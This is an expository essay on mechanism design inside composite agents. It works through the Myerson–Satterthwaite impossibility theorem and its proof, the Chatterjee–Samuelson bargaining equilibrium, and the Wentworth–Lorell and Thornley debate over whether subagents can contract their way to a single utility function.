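# Private information and the impossibility of efficient bargaining between subagents

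## Subagents, hidden values and three standards of efficiency

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how decision-making rules perform when the people subject to them hold private information. Its results may also apply inside a single agent. A firm has divisions that compete for one budget, and a person may want both to finish a report and to go for a walk. A *subagent* is a part of a larger agent that an observer can describe as having its own goals, and sometimes its own beliefs. A *composite agent* is an agent whose choices result from the interaction of its subagents. Theorists of agency dispute whether composite agents must behave like a single maximiser of expected utility, and the answer depends partly on whether the subagents can strike every bargain that would benefit them all. Two parties who keep their word and can talk for as long as they like may still miss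 some of these bargains, because each knows something the other does not.

### The hour

In the smallest useful case, subagent A controls the agent's next hour and subagent B wants it. The hour is worth *a* to A and *b* to B, both numbers between 0 and 1. Each subagent knows its own value and considers every possible value for the other equally likely. B can pay A in an internal currency they share. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.6, a transfer at a price of 0.5 leaves each better off by 0.1.

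Suppose A and B must each state a value for the hour, and B buys it from A at the midpoint of the two stated values whenever B's is higher. If A's true value is 0.4 and B's is 0.6, an honest pair would trade at 0.5. But A can expect to gain more by exaggerating, even if B tells the truth. If A states 0.4, it trades with 60% of the Bs it might face, at an average price of 0.55, for an expected gain of 0.09. If A claims 0.6, it trades with only 40% of them, but the average price rises to 0.7 and the expected gain to 0.12. B has the mirror-image reason to claim 0.4. When both follow these incentives, A's stated value is higher than B's, so they don't trade and they lose the 0.2 they could have gained between them.

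Both parties have reason to exaggerate. By exaggerating, A loses trades on which it stood to gain little, but it gets a better price on the rest. Once each allows for the other's exaggeration, both exaggerate less, but they don't stop. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gives the resulting bids, which Chatterjee and Samuelson had worked out earlier: A asks for 2*a*/3 + 1/4 and B offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. The hour then changes hands only if *b* exceeds *a* by at least 1/4. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.6, A asks for about 0.52 and B offers about 0.48, so they narrowly fail to trade.

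This pair also fails to trade if one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If A names the price, its best choice is 0.7, halfway between its own value and 1, and B declines. If B names the price, it offers 0.3, half its own value, and A declines. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's economics prize, goes through the same three procedures and attributes the failure of all three to each side trying to get better terms by naming a price other than its true value.

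### The vocabulary

A subagent's *type* is everything it knows that the others do not, which here is a single number. The *prior* is the probability distribution over types before anyone learns anything private. Here, A's and B's types are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A *mechanism* is any set of rules that turns the parties' messages into a decision and, if there is a currency, into payments. The midpoint rule and ordinary haggling are both mechanisms.

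*Quasi-linear utility* means value plus money. If B gets the hour at price *p*, B gains *b* − *p* and A gains *p* − *a*. These gains add up to *b* − *a* whatever the price, so the price only affects how they divide the total. This is a strong assumption because it requires a currency of which one more unit is worth the same to every subagent, however much that subagent already holds, and an agent may not contain one.

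Three properties of mechanisms carry most of the theory:

- A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if each party does best, in expectation, by reporting its type truthfully when the others do. The midpoint rule fails this test, as the gap between 0.09 and 0.12 shows.
- A mechanism is *individually rational* if no party expects to lose by joining. Since A already controls the hour, A can refuse to deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite apply the condition after each party has learned its own value and before it learns the other's, so that even an A with a value of 0.9 must be willing to take part. They do not require that nobody ever regrets the result.
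- *Budget balance* holds if payments among the parties sum to zero. What B pays, A receives, and no outsider tops up the price.

The *first best* is the gain the parties would make if every beneficial trade happened. The *second best* is the largest gain that any mechanism with all three properties can achieve. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no such mechanism transfers the hour to B every time B values it more, so the second best in the hour example is smaller than the first best.

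### Why one theorem can cover every procedure

The revelation principle, which several economists found independently in the 1970s, makes it possible to prove a claim about all mechanisms without listing them. No list could be complete, because the parties might make alternating offers, hire a mediator, bluff or set deadlines, with endless variations. But for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible mechanism in which the parties just report their types and the outcomes are the same. An equilibrium here is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party can expect to do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

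In any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, a party of type *t* behaves in some way *m*(*t*). We can build a new procedure in which each party confidentially reports a type to a mediator, who works out how a party of that type would have behaved in the old procedure and carries out whatever would have followed. A party of type *t* that reported some other type *s* would get exactly what it would have got by behaving as *m*(*s*) in the old procedure. It could have done that there but preferred *m*(*t*), so it has no reason to lie in the new procedure.

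For the hour, the construction takes the midpoint rule and builds the shading into it. A and B report *a* and *b*. If *b* is at least 1/4 above *a*, B gets the hour and pays (*a* + *b* + 1/2)/3; otherwise A keeps it. Honest reporting is now an equilibrium, but it produces no extra trades. The pair at 0.4 and 0.6 still doesn't trade, this time because the rules leave the hour with A. So to show that no procedure can reach some result, it is enough to show that no truthful reporting mechanism can. The proof uses a mediator, but the conclusion also holds for subagents that have none.

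The principle is better at setting limits than at predicting outcomes, because a mechanism may have several equilibria, and truthful reporting may be only one of them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a finding by Leininger, Linhart and Radner that the midpoint rule has uncountably many other equilibria, with results ranging from the best attainable to no gain at all. The argument also does not apply to subagents that are not in equilibrium, for instance because they have wrong beliefs about how the others behave.

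### Ex ante, interim and ex post

Whether a lost trade counts as inefficient depends on when it is judged, and by whose knowledge. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency, which combine three moments of judgement with the choice of whether to count incentive constraints as real limits. *Ex ante* means before any agent knows its type, *interim* means when each agent knows only its own type, and *ex post* means when all types are known.

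An example from Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, shows how the three standards differ. It has a seller and a buyer, whom A and B can replace if each has just two possible values for the hour. The hour is worth 0 or 80 to A and 100 or 20 to B, each with probability one half. A is eager to trade at 0 and reluctant at 80, while B is eager at 100 and reluctant at 20. Trade benefits the pair unless both are reluctant.

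Splitting the difference fails here too, because an eager A does better by pretending to be reluctant. An eager A who tells the truth sells at 10 or 50, depending on B's type, and expects 30. If it pretends to be reluctant, it sells at 90 half the time and expects 45.

Myerson therefore looks for plans that honest parties would stick to. Let two eager parties always trade at 50. When an eager party meets a reluctant one, let them trade with probability *q*, at a price that leaves the eager party a margin of *y*. Trade between them creates a gain of 20 in all, so *y* can be at most 20, or the reluctant party would lose. Honesty gives an eager party ½*qy* + ½·50. Pretending to be reluctant gives it ½*q*(100 − *y*), since it then trades only if the other is eager. Honesty is at least as good as long as *q* is no more than 25/(50 − *y*). Myerson sets *q* at that ceiling and works out three plans:

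| Plan | *y* | *q* | Expected gain if eager | Expected gain if reluctant | Expected gain before types are known | Chance of losing a good trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-trade | 20 | 5/6 | 33.33 | 0 | 16.67 | 1/12 |
| Middle | 10 | 5/8 | 28.13 | 3.13 | 15.63 | 3/16 |
| Low-trade | 0 | 1/2 | 25 | 5 | 15 | 1/4 |

The high-trade plan is efficient ex ante. Subagents that did not yet know their types would both choose it, and no incentive-compatible plan offers both of them more. The low-trade plan is ex ante inefficient because it gives each subagent 15 instead of the 16.67 available under the high-trade plan.

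The low-trade plan is efficient after all when judged at the interim stage. If A is reluctant, A expects 5 from this plan and nothing from the high-trade plan, so every reluctant type would object to switching. Myerson counts a plan as interim efficient when no other incentive-compatible plan is better for every type of every party, and all three plans meet this standard.

All three plans fail the ex post standard, because each sometimes leaves the hour with A when B values it more. Each party's expected gain would be 17.5 if every good trade went through, but it is only 16.67 under the high-trade plan. That plan has to forgo some good trades to keep the parties honest. An eager party must get 33.33 under it because it could get 33.33 by pretending to be reluctant. Economists call this an *information rent*, meaning a gain that a party must be left with so that it does not misreport its type.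 If *q* were raised above 5/6, an eager party would gain more by pretending than by telling the truth.

The figures also depend on A and B reporting separately. Myerson notes that if A learned of B's eagerness before making its own report, an eager A would expect 66.67 from lying under the high-trade plan and only 50 from honesty. Separate reporting is a procedural detail between two firms, but it could easily determine whether the plan works inside one agent, where one part may overhear another.

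Interim efficiency also does not guarantee that the parties will keep to a rule. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone in an economy might vote to replace a rule that is efficient given incentive constraints. They call a rule *durable* if it can resist such unanimous rejection, and they show that efficient durable rules exist.

The choice of standard matters for composite agents because it determines which alternatives count as available. An outcome is *dominated* if there is an available alternative that at least one subagent prefers and none opposes. Leaving the hour with A when A values it at 0.4 and the other subagent values it at 0.6 looks dominated, since both would prefer a transfer at a price of 0.5. Anyone who knew both values could have arranged that transfer, but neither subagent knew both, and a rule that promised such transfers for every pair of values would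 have given them reason to lie.

According to *Robust Efficient Decision Rules* (Čopič 2017), Holmstrom and Myerson saw no use for an ex post standard that allows for incentives, because once all types are known no information problem remains, and the classical test, which ignores incentives, is the right one. Čopič objects that a rule nobody can implement is not a more efficient alternative to one that somebody can. The objection seems right as a way of comparing rules, but the ex post loss remains, and an observer who sees only the composite agent's behavior will see it pass up something that all its parts would have preferred.

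### Tastes, facts, promises and haggling

In the hour example, the private information is about tastes. If A found out *b*, it would bargain differently, but the hour would be worth as much to A as before. Private information about facts is different because it can change how much the other subagent should value the hour. Suppose only A knows that a phone call is likely to interrupt the hour. A's willingness to sell is then evidence that the hour is worth less to B, so B has to consider the hour's quality as well as its price.

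The problem between A and B requires a conflict of goals as well as a difference in what they know. Subagents with the same goals but different information have no motive to mislead one another, so their problem is how to communicate. Marschak and Radner's theory of teams, from 1972, belongs to an early line of work that studied the resources that communication and computation require and left incentives aside.

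The problem of hidden values also differs from other ways a bargain can fail. B might take the hour today in return for tomorrow's and then keep both, a broken promise that enforcement would prevent. B might promise to spend the hour on something A also cares about and then secretly do something else. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard, and better monitoring would help. Or the two might argue for so long that little of the hour remains, in which case they need a quicker procedure. None of these remedies solves the problem of hidden values. Even with binding promises, full monitoring and messages that take no time or effort, an A who values the hour at 0.4 and a B who values it at 0.6 still gain by shading their reports.

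The distinction bears on the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that, without transaction costs, free trade in property rights leads to an efficient allocation regardless of who owns what at the start. Myerson treats incentive constraints as one source of those costs. Coase's claim still holds on that reading, but its condition becomes much harder to meet, because an agent whose parts communicate effortlessly and always keep their promises may still have transaction costs if each part can hide its values from the others.

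## The argument that subagents will contract away every wasted gain

Subagents that lose a shared gain, as A and B lose 0.2 over the hour, have a reason to look for an arrangement that recovers it. Some theorists of agency argue that competent subagents will always find one, and that once they have recovered every such gain, they will act together as a single utility maximiser. John Wentworth, who co-wrote the fullest statement of this argument, had earlier argued the opposite.

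### From a committee to a single maximiser

Theorists often justify describing a system as a utility maximiser by citing coherence theorems, which hold roughly that a system either maximises some utility function or throws resources away. For instance, a system that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, which is called a money pump. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, pointed to a gap in this reasoning. Suppose a committee of two can change its pizza topping only if both members agree. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushroom, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it already has. Nobody can pump money out of it, because it never trades in a cycle. But a utility function over toppings cannot express a preference for whichever topping the committee already has. Wentworth showed that a committee whose members each have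 a veto can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options.

His main real example was a financial market, where the hidden variable is who owns what. Suppose Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. Alice's utility is log *p* + ½ log *m* and Bob's is ½ log *p* + log *m*, where *p* and *m* are the peppers and mushrooms each holds. At a price of three peppers per mushroom, Alice is content to hold six peppers for every mushroom, and Bob one and a half. An outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, he declines. The market price is the same in both cases, so an observer who sees only prices cannot predict whether the market will accept the offer.

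Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed Wentworth's mind. Wentworth had described two offers to him. In the first, Alice would lose one pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms. In the second, Alice would gain three peppers and Bob would lose two mushrooms. Alice would veto the first and Bob would veto the second, even though accepting both would give Alice two more peppers and leave Bob with as many mushrooms as before. Soares replied that competent traders would accept both offers, and that Alice would then give Bob one of the two peppers she gained.

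He added that they could manage even without side payments. Suppose Alice and Bob both know that one of two offers is coming, with equal probability. Either Alice gains a million dollars and Bob loses one dollar, or the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever arrives, each expects to gain almost half a million. Soares granted that the parties would need some idea of what each considers fair, and that many existing systems fail to take sure gains. He did not expect the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading energy, for example. His claim was about parts that are clever and want more of what they value.

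In both of his examples, everyone can see who gains. Alice knows Bob would like a free pepper, and both would accept the million-dollar agreement at any plausible value they place on a dollar. Bargaining over the hour is harder because A cannot tell whether B values it more.

### Two vetoes and a contract

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, retract the earlier conclusion and argue that incomplete preferences do lead to waste. They cast themselves as the subagents. John and David must share a pizza, and their utilities are as follows:

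| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David get three chances to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen alternative, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

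No utility function fits the pair's choices. The pair will not swap anchovy for mushroom or pepperoni, or either of those for anchovy. If we treated each missing preference as a tie, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have the same utility as each other, but the pair prefers pepperoni.

John and David can remedy this by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and in exchange David gives up his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

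This exchange could hurt David if chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni come up much more often than chances to swap mushroom for anchovy, because he would give up a lot of anchovy and get little back. Wentworth and Lorell therefore add a lottery. When the two sign the contract, a random draw determines whether each concession takes effect, with the odds set so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only remaining change is that they get pepperoni in place of some mushroom, which both of them want.

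The numbers are easy to work out if the pair starts with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. Three offers can then arrive in 64 equally likely sequences, which end as follows (the last column gives averages over the lottery):

| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | Only John gives way | Both give way | John gives way; David does with probability 2/3 |
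|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 13 | 19 | 17 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 | 37 |

If both always give way, anchovy becomes rarer, so David should give way only some of the time. If he does so with probability 2/3, anchovy returns to 9, mushroom falls from 4 to 1, and pepperoni rises from 14 to 17. John and David each expect to gain 3/64 of a unit of utility. The contract has to be binding because one time in three John loses his veto while David keeps his, which leaves John 5/64 of a unit worse off than if he had never signed.

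Wentworth and Lorell generalise the example by defining *strongly incomplete* preferences. A system has them if, for some options X, Y and Z, it prefers Y to X but has no preference between Z and either of the others. In the pizza example, X is mushroom, Y is pepperoni and Z is anchovy. Raising the probability that the system swaps X for Z makes it end up with Z more often, and raising the probability that it swaps Z for Y offsets this. Both effects are continuous, so some pair of swap probabilities leaves the frequency of Z unchanged and moves some probability from X to Y.

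If there is no such triple, the system already has a utility function. We can sort the options into groups so that the system has no preferences within a group and at least one preference between any two groups. If it prefers one member of a group to one member of another, it must prefer every member of the first group to every member of the second, since any exception would create either such a triple or a preference inside a group. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives the utilities. So the subagents can still sign an improving contract as long as preferences are strongly incomplete, and once no such contract remains, the composite agent is a utility maximiser.

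In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, one reader objected that the lottery can still waste a sure gain. Suppose offers to swap Z for Y come three times as often as offers to swap X for Z. By the reader's reckoning, the subagents would then accept every swap of X for Z but only a third of the swaps of Z for Y. If one offer of each kind arrived, in that order, they would complete the move from X to Y only a third of the time. Wentworth replied that he and Lorell had not claimed to have found the best contract, but that some improving contract exists whenever preferences are strongly incomplete, so preferences that leave no room for improvement cannot be strongly incomplete. This is a good answer to the reader, but the argument is then about where bargaining would have to stop, and it leaves open whether the subagents get that far.

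### Four premises

The argument concludes that a composite agent will come to maximise a single utility function. It needs four premises:

1. **Shared beliefs.** The subagents agree on how likely each future offer is.
2. **Free and binding contracts.** They can make any contract they like at no cost, and none of them can back out later.
3. **Known preferences.** Each knows enough about what the others want to tell which contracts would benefit everyone.
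4. **No bargaining breakdown.** If some contract would benefit everyone, they agree on one.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the first premise. If John and David expected different offers, there might be no odds that both found attractive, although they could perhaps bet or insure each other instead. Wentworth and Lorell assume much of the second premise by allowing arbitrary contracts. They never state the third, but both parties in their example can see the whole utility table. They do state the fourth, writing that once arbitrary contracts are possible, only a bargaining problem remains, and the system could end up with a dominated result only "if there's some kind of bargaining breakdown".

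A smaller condition is that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd in a single pair of minds. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that something else might do the looking ahead, such as a designer, evolution or the training of a machine-learning system. Another condition is that the offers the contract relies on must have some chance of arriving. If nobody will ever offer pepperoni to a pair that holds anchovy, John gains nothing from David's concession. A reader gave irreversible choices as an example, imagining John and David on a desert island, waiting for a boat that can save only one of them. The reader expected them to fight over the place rather than sign a contract.

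Another reader pointed out that complete preferences are not enough to make an agent maximise *expected* utility. The preferences must also satisfy independence, which means that a preference between two lotteries stays the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Wentworth replied that he had not looked into independence much.

The most relevant challenge for hidden values is a short comment in the same thread. The commenter doubts that subagents can always contract their way to complete preferences. Making contracts may take substantial resources, and even when it takes none, agreeing to them may not be in everyone's interest, for the same reasons that rational agents cannot always trade efficiently. The commenter cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, under which two parties with hidden values cannot count on making every beneficial trade. The commenter anticipates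 the reply that "smart contracts" could disclose private information under set conditions, but thinks these would probably take substantial resources too.

The commenter does not apply the theorem to the pizza example, where hidden values do less harm than one might expect. Suppose John and David know each other's rankings but not how strongly the other feels. The contract in which David gives way with probability 2/3 still benefits both. Its odds depend only on how often each offer comes, and its benefit depends only on both preferring pepperoni to mushroom, so they could sign it without asking each other anything.

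They might still haggle over the odds. With the utilities in the table, John gains if David gives way with any probability above 5/12, while David gains a little even if he always gives way. David could claim that he barely prefers pepperoni to mushroom, so that he has little to lose by refusing, and hold out for 1/2. That would raise his expected gain to 4/64 and cut John's to 1/64. If John meanwhile held out for 5/6, they would sign nothing. But they can easily settle this, since both can see that 2/3 would leave each of them better off.

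Hidden rankings are a more serious problem. If John thinks David may prefer mushroom to pepperoni, he can no longer find a contract that is sure to help them both, and has to go by what David tells him. Similarly, no single price for the hour is sure to benefit both A and B, because some values of *a* are above it and some values of *b* are below it, and neither can rely on what the other reports. This connects the third premise to the fourth, because when subagents do not know what the others want, bargaining can break down even though none of them has made a mistake. Greater competence of the kind Soares had in mind would not prevent this.

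### Avoiding waste without complete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the conclusion for a different reason, which would stand even if all four premises held. He had proposed that incomplete preferences might help in building AI systems that do not resist shutdown, which prompted Wentworth and Lorell to write their post. In his comments on the post, he argues that the waste comes from the veto rule, not from the missing preferences. Under that rule, John and David consider only the next swap and reject it if either of them ranks the new pizza below the current one.

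Thornley offers another rule, which he calls the Caprice Rule. An agent that follows it rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. Suppose John and David hold mushroom and know that they can get pepperoni only by accepting anchovy first. The veto rule would have them keep the mushroom, but the Caprice Rule forbids this because both prefer pepperoni. They therefore accept the anchovy and then either keep it or trade it for pepperoni. Either way, they avoid ending up with a pizza that both would have traded for another available one, and they still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, or between anchovy and mushroom.

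Wentworth replied that such an agent has to know in advance which trades will be available. When somebody offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom, they don't yet know whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. He suspected that Thornley's examples depended heavily on small decision trees, in which most trades have no chance of occurring.

Thornley answered that the Caprice Rule extends easily to uncertain offers. Suppose the chance of a later pepperoni offer is one half, and the agent would accept it with probability *p*. Taking the anchovy now amounts to a lottery that yields pepperoni with probability *p*/2 and anchovy otherwise. The agent chooses whichever it prefers of this lottery and the mushroom, and if it has no preference, neither choice is dominated. The same reasoning covers the 64 sequences above. John and David each get a lower expected utility from keeping both vetoes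 than from the contract with the lottery, so an agent that applied the rule to whole plans would not keep both.

Thornley seems to be right that an agent can avoid dominated outcomes without completing its preferences. Wentworth's stronger observation is that in all of Thornley's examples the agent is indifferent between its original preferences and a completed version of them. Thornley accepts that this is a problem for his project. An agent with a gap in its preferences has no evident reason to keep it, because filling it would not lead to any choice that the agent now disprefers. Another reader suggested that a Caprice agent would fill its gaps anyway, one decision at a time. Thornley agreed in part, but said its preferences would become complete only after it had faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen.

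Some readers also doubted that the difference would ever show in an agent's behaviour. One argued that an agent which picks an undominated plan and sticks to it looks just like an agent with complete preferences. Thornley's counterexample was an agent that swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then declines to swap A for a slightly improved B. The reader replied that a maximiser that liked A best might do the same, taking a roundabout way to A. A single run of choices may not settle the matter, but Thornley also describes a pattern over many choices that a utility maximiser could not produce, in which the agent reliably chooses the improved B over B but chooses at random between A and either of them.

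This dispute does not depend on hidden information. To apply the Caprice Rule, an agent must know all of its utility functions, because it compares plans by all of them at once. If those functions belong to subagents that keep their values private, someone would first have to ask for them, and A and B would have the same kind of reason to misreport their values as they had when bargaining over the hour.

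## The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem and its proof

A and B cannot trust each other's reports about the hour, but they could look for rules that make it in their interest to be honest. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), William Vickrey worked out such rules for a whole market. A public agency asks sellers and buyers to report their supply and demand, and it bases each trader's payment on the others' reports. Traders then have no direct way to get better terms by misreporting.

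Under Vickrey's idea, B gets the hour if it states a higher value than A does. B then pays the value A stated, and A receives the value B stated. Overstating its value can change the outcome only by making B buy the hour for more than it is worth to B, and understating can only make B miss the hour at a price below that worth. B therefore does best by stating its true value whatever A states, and the same holds for A. As a result, the trade happens whenever B values the hour more than A does, including when A's value is 0.4 and B's is 0.6.

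But in that trade B pays 0.4 and A receives 0.6, so an outsider has to put in 0.2. In every trade the outsider pays *b* − *a*, the whole gain from the trade. Vickrey saw the same problem in his market, where the agency pays suppliers more than it collects from purchasers, and he doubted the expense could ever be justified. As far as he could tell, any cheaper version either required outside knowledge of the right price or gave traders a reason to misreport again.

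Under Vickrey's rules, the truth is each party's best report whatever the other does. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet required only incentive compatibility, under which honesty has to be best on average. Their rules made every good trade happen without a subsidy, but a party that already knew its own value might expect to lose by taking part. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, in a trade between two parties, no rules can avoid this defect and still make every good trade happen without a subsidy.

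### What the theorem states

The theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible thing. It assumes the following:

- Each party knows its own value and regards the other's as a random draw from a known distribution. The two values are independent.
- Each distribution has positive density throughout some interval, so there are no gaps in the values a party might have. The two intervals overlap, and by more than a single point.
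- Both parties are risk-neutral and have quasi-linear utility, so each cares only about its expected value plus money.

Under these assumptions, no mechanism has all four of these properties: it is incentive compatible, it is individually rational for parties that know their own values, it needs no outside money, and it gives the thing to whichever party values it more.

The conditions on the mechanism are mild, which makes the theorem stronger. Honesty and taking part have to benefit A and B only in expectation, and budget balance doesn't have to mean that A receives exactly what B pays. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem for mechanisms in which an outsider may lose money on some trades, provided it does not lose on average.

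### The proof

Suppose a mechanism makes honesty the best strategy for both subagents and gives B the hour whenever *b* is higher than *a*. A then sells the hour half the time when its value is 0.5 and 60% of the time when its value is 0.4.

An A at 0.4 could claim to be at 0.5. It would then sell on the same occasions and receive the same payments as a real 0.5, but give up 0.1 less in value with each sale. Since a sale happens with probability 0.5, the lie would bring it 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 more than an honest A at 0.5 expects. Honesty must be at least as profitable as this lie, so an honest A at 0.4 must also expect at least 0.05 more than an honest A at 0.5.

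The opposite lie sets an upper limit. An A at 0.5 that claimed 0.4 would sell 60% of the time and get 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 less than an honest A at 0.4. The difference between what the two honest types get must therefore lie between 0.05 and 0.06. With smaller steps, the two limits converge to exactly 0.055.

In symbols, let U(*a*) be the gain that an A with value *a* expects, and p(*a*) its chance of selling. For any higher value *a*′, the two lies give

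(*a*′ − *a*) p(*a*) ≥ U(*a*) − U(*a*′) ≥ (*a*′ − *a*) p(*a*′).

So as A's value rises, its expected gain falls at the rate p(*a*), whatever payments the mechanism's designer chooses. Once the designer has settled which trades happen, the requirement that A report honestly determines how its gain varies with its value, and payments can only raise or lower the gains of all A's types by the same amount.

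An A that values the hour at 1 has the least to gain, and it will refuse to take part unless it expects a gain of at least zero. Adding up the differences from there shows that an A with value *a* must expect a gain of at least (1 − *a*)²/2, which is its information rent. By the same argument, a B with value *b* must expect at least *b*²/2. An A with value 0.4 and a B with value 0.6 must each expect at least 0.18.

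An A at 0.4 faces a B with a higher value 60% of the time, and those trades gain 0.3 on average, so A's trades create 0.18 on average, all of which A must expect to keep. The same is true of B, but each trade produces only one gain for them to share.

Averaged over all values, A and B each receive a rent of 1/6, for a total of 1/3. The trades create only 1/6, because B has the higher value half the time and the average difference is then 1/3. Payments between A and B cannot add to the total, since whatever B pays, A receives. The mechanism is therefore short by 1/6, and no such mechanism exists without a subsidy. If A and B used d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's approach to balance the payments anyway, an A with value 1 and a B with value 0 would have expected losses that sum to at least 1/6.

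### The smallest subsidy

The argument for other distributions is the same, except that even the worst-placed types may have something to gain. Let F₁(*t*) be the probability that A's value is at most *t*, and F₂(*t*) the same for B. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the smallest subsidy that would make every good trade possible is

∫ (1 − F₂(*t*)) F₁(*t*) d*t*, taken over the overlap of the two intervals.

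F₁(*t*) is the chance that A would sell at a price of *t*, and 1 − F₂(*t*) is the chance that B would buy at it. Their product is the chance that *t* would suit both. The gain from a trade, *b* − *a*, is the length of the range of prices that suit both parties, so adding up these chances over all prices gives the expected gain. The subsidy is the same sum taken only over prices where the two intervals overlap. Both factors are positive there, so the subsidy is positive, which gives the theorem again.

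For the hour, the intervals coincide and the integral of (1 − *t*)*t* from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so the outsider would have to pay in as much as the whole first-best gain. A narrower overlap reduces the subsidy but does not eliminate it. Suppose A's value is uniform between 0 and 0.6 and B's between 0.4 and 1. B values the hour more than A does about 94% of the time, and the expected gain is about 0.40. A and B would still need a subsidy of about 0.14 to trade whenever B values the hour more.

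*Incomplete Information Bargaining with Applications to Mergers, Investment, and Vertical Integration* (Loertscher and Marx, 2021) gives a shorter proof based on Vickrey's payments. B pays A's stated value or B's own lowest possible value, whichever is higher. A receives B's stated value or A's own highest possible value, whichever is lower. Both do best by being honest, every beneficial trade happens, and the worst-placed types expect a gain of exactly zero, so no type gets more than it must. When the intervals overlap, A almost always receives more than B pays. Any other efficient mechanism must give every type at least as much, so it runs at least as large a deficit.

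When the intervals do not overlap, A and B can reach the efficient outcome without reporting their values. If A's value never exceeds 0.4 and B's is never below 0.6, they can always trade at 0.5. Neither loses anything by being honest, because no report would change the outcome. If A's value is always higher than B's, there are no gains from trade.

### The best bargain without a subsidy

A and B cannot make every good trade, so they must choose which ones to give up. Suppose a mechanism lets an A with value *a* trade a little more often with a B with value *b*. Each extra trade creates *b* − *a*, but it also raises the rents of others, because every A with a lower value could imitate this A and every B with a higher value could imitate this B. They make up a fraction *a* of the possible As and a fraction 1 − *b* of the possible Bs, so the extra rent is *a* + 1 − *b*, or 1 minus the gap between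 the two values.

A trade thus covers the rents it causes only if the gap is at least 1/2. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in any unsubsidised bargain over the hour that both parties are free to refuse, the gap must average at least 1/2 across the trades that happen. If every mutually beneficial trade happened, the gap would average only 1/3.

Trades with wide gaps leave something over, and this can pay for trades with narrower ones. It makes sense to add the widest of these first, because they create the most gain and need the least rent. The money runs out when the gap reaches 1/4:

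| Gap between *b* and *a* | Chance of such a pair | Gain from trade | Rents it requires | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | 12.5% | 0.083 | 0.042 | +0.042 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 15.6% | 0.057 | 0.099 | −0.042 |
| 0 to 1/4 | 21.9% | 0.026 | 0.193 | −0.167 |

The best mechanism therefore gives B the hour only when *b* exceeds *a* by at least 1/4. It loses 44% of the good trades but only about 16% of the gain, because the trades it loses are the least valuable. The second-best gain is 9/64, or about 0.141, compared with a first-best gain of about 0.167.

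The bottom row also shows why the subsidy is so large. An outsider would have to put in 0.167 to recover trades worth 0.026. The money would not be wasted, since A and B would keep it. But inside an agent it would have to come from a third subagent, which might prefer to charge for its help.

For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite find the best mechanism by the same kind of accounting. They adjust A's value up and B's value down to allow for the rents, and let the two trade only if B's adjusted value is still higher. For the hour, the adjusted values are 4*a*/3 for A and (4*b* − 1)/3 for B, so they again trade only if *b* exceeds *a* by at least 1/4. The share of the possible gain that the best mechanism achieves depends on the distributions, but Liu and colleagues prove that it is never less than half when the values are independent.

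### Splitting the difference

A and B can reach the second best without a mediator by using the midpoint rule, which Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). In equilibrium, A bids 2*a*/3 + 1/4 and B bids 2*b*/3 + 1/12, and it is easy to check that neither can do better by changing its own bid.

If B bids this way, its offers are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. If A raises its ask slightly above *s*, it loses the trades in which B offers just about *s*, each of which is worth *s* − *a* to A, but it gains half the increase whenever B offers more than that. The two effects balance when *s* − *a* equals half of 3/4 − *s*, which gives *s* = 2*a*/3 + 1/4. B's calculation is the same with the roles reversed.

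An A with a value above 3/4 is an exception, because under the formula it would ask for less than the hour is worth to it. This does no harm, since no B offers more than 3/4. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' version, such an A asks for its true value instead, a B with a value below 1/4 offers its true value, and neither ever trades.

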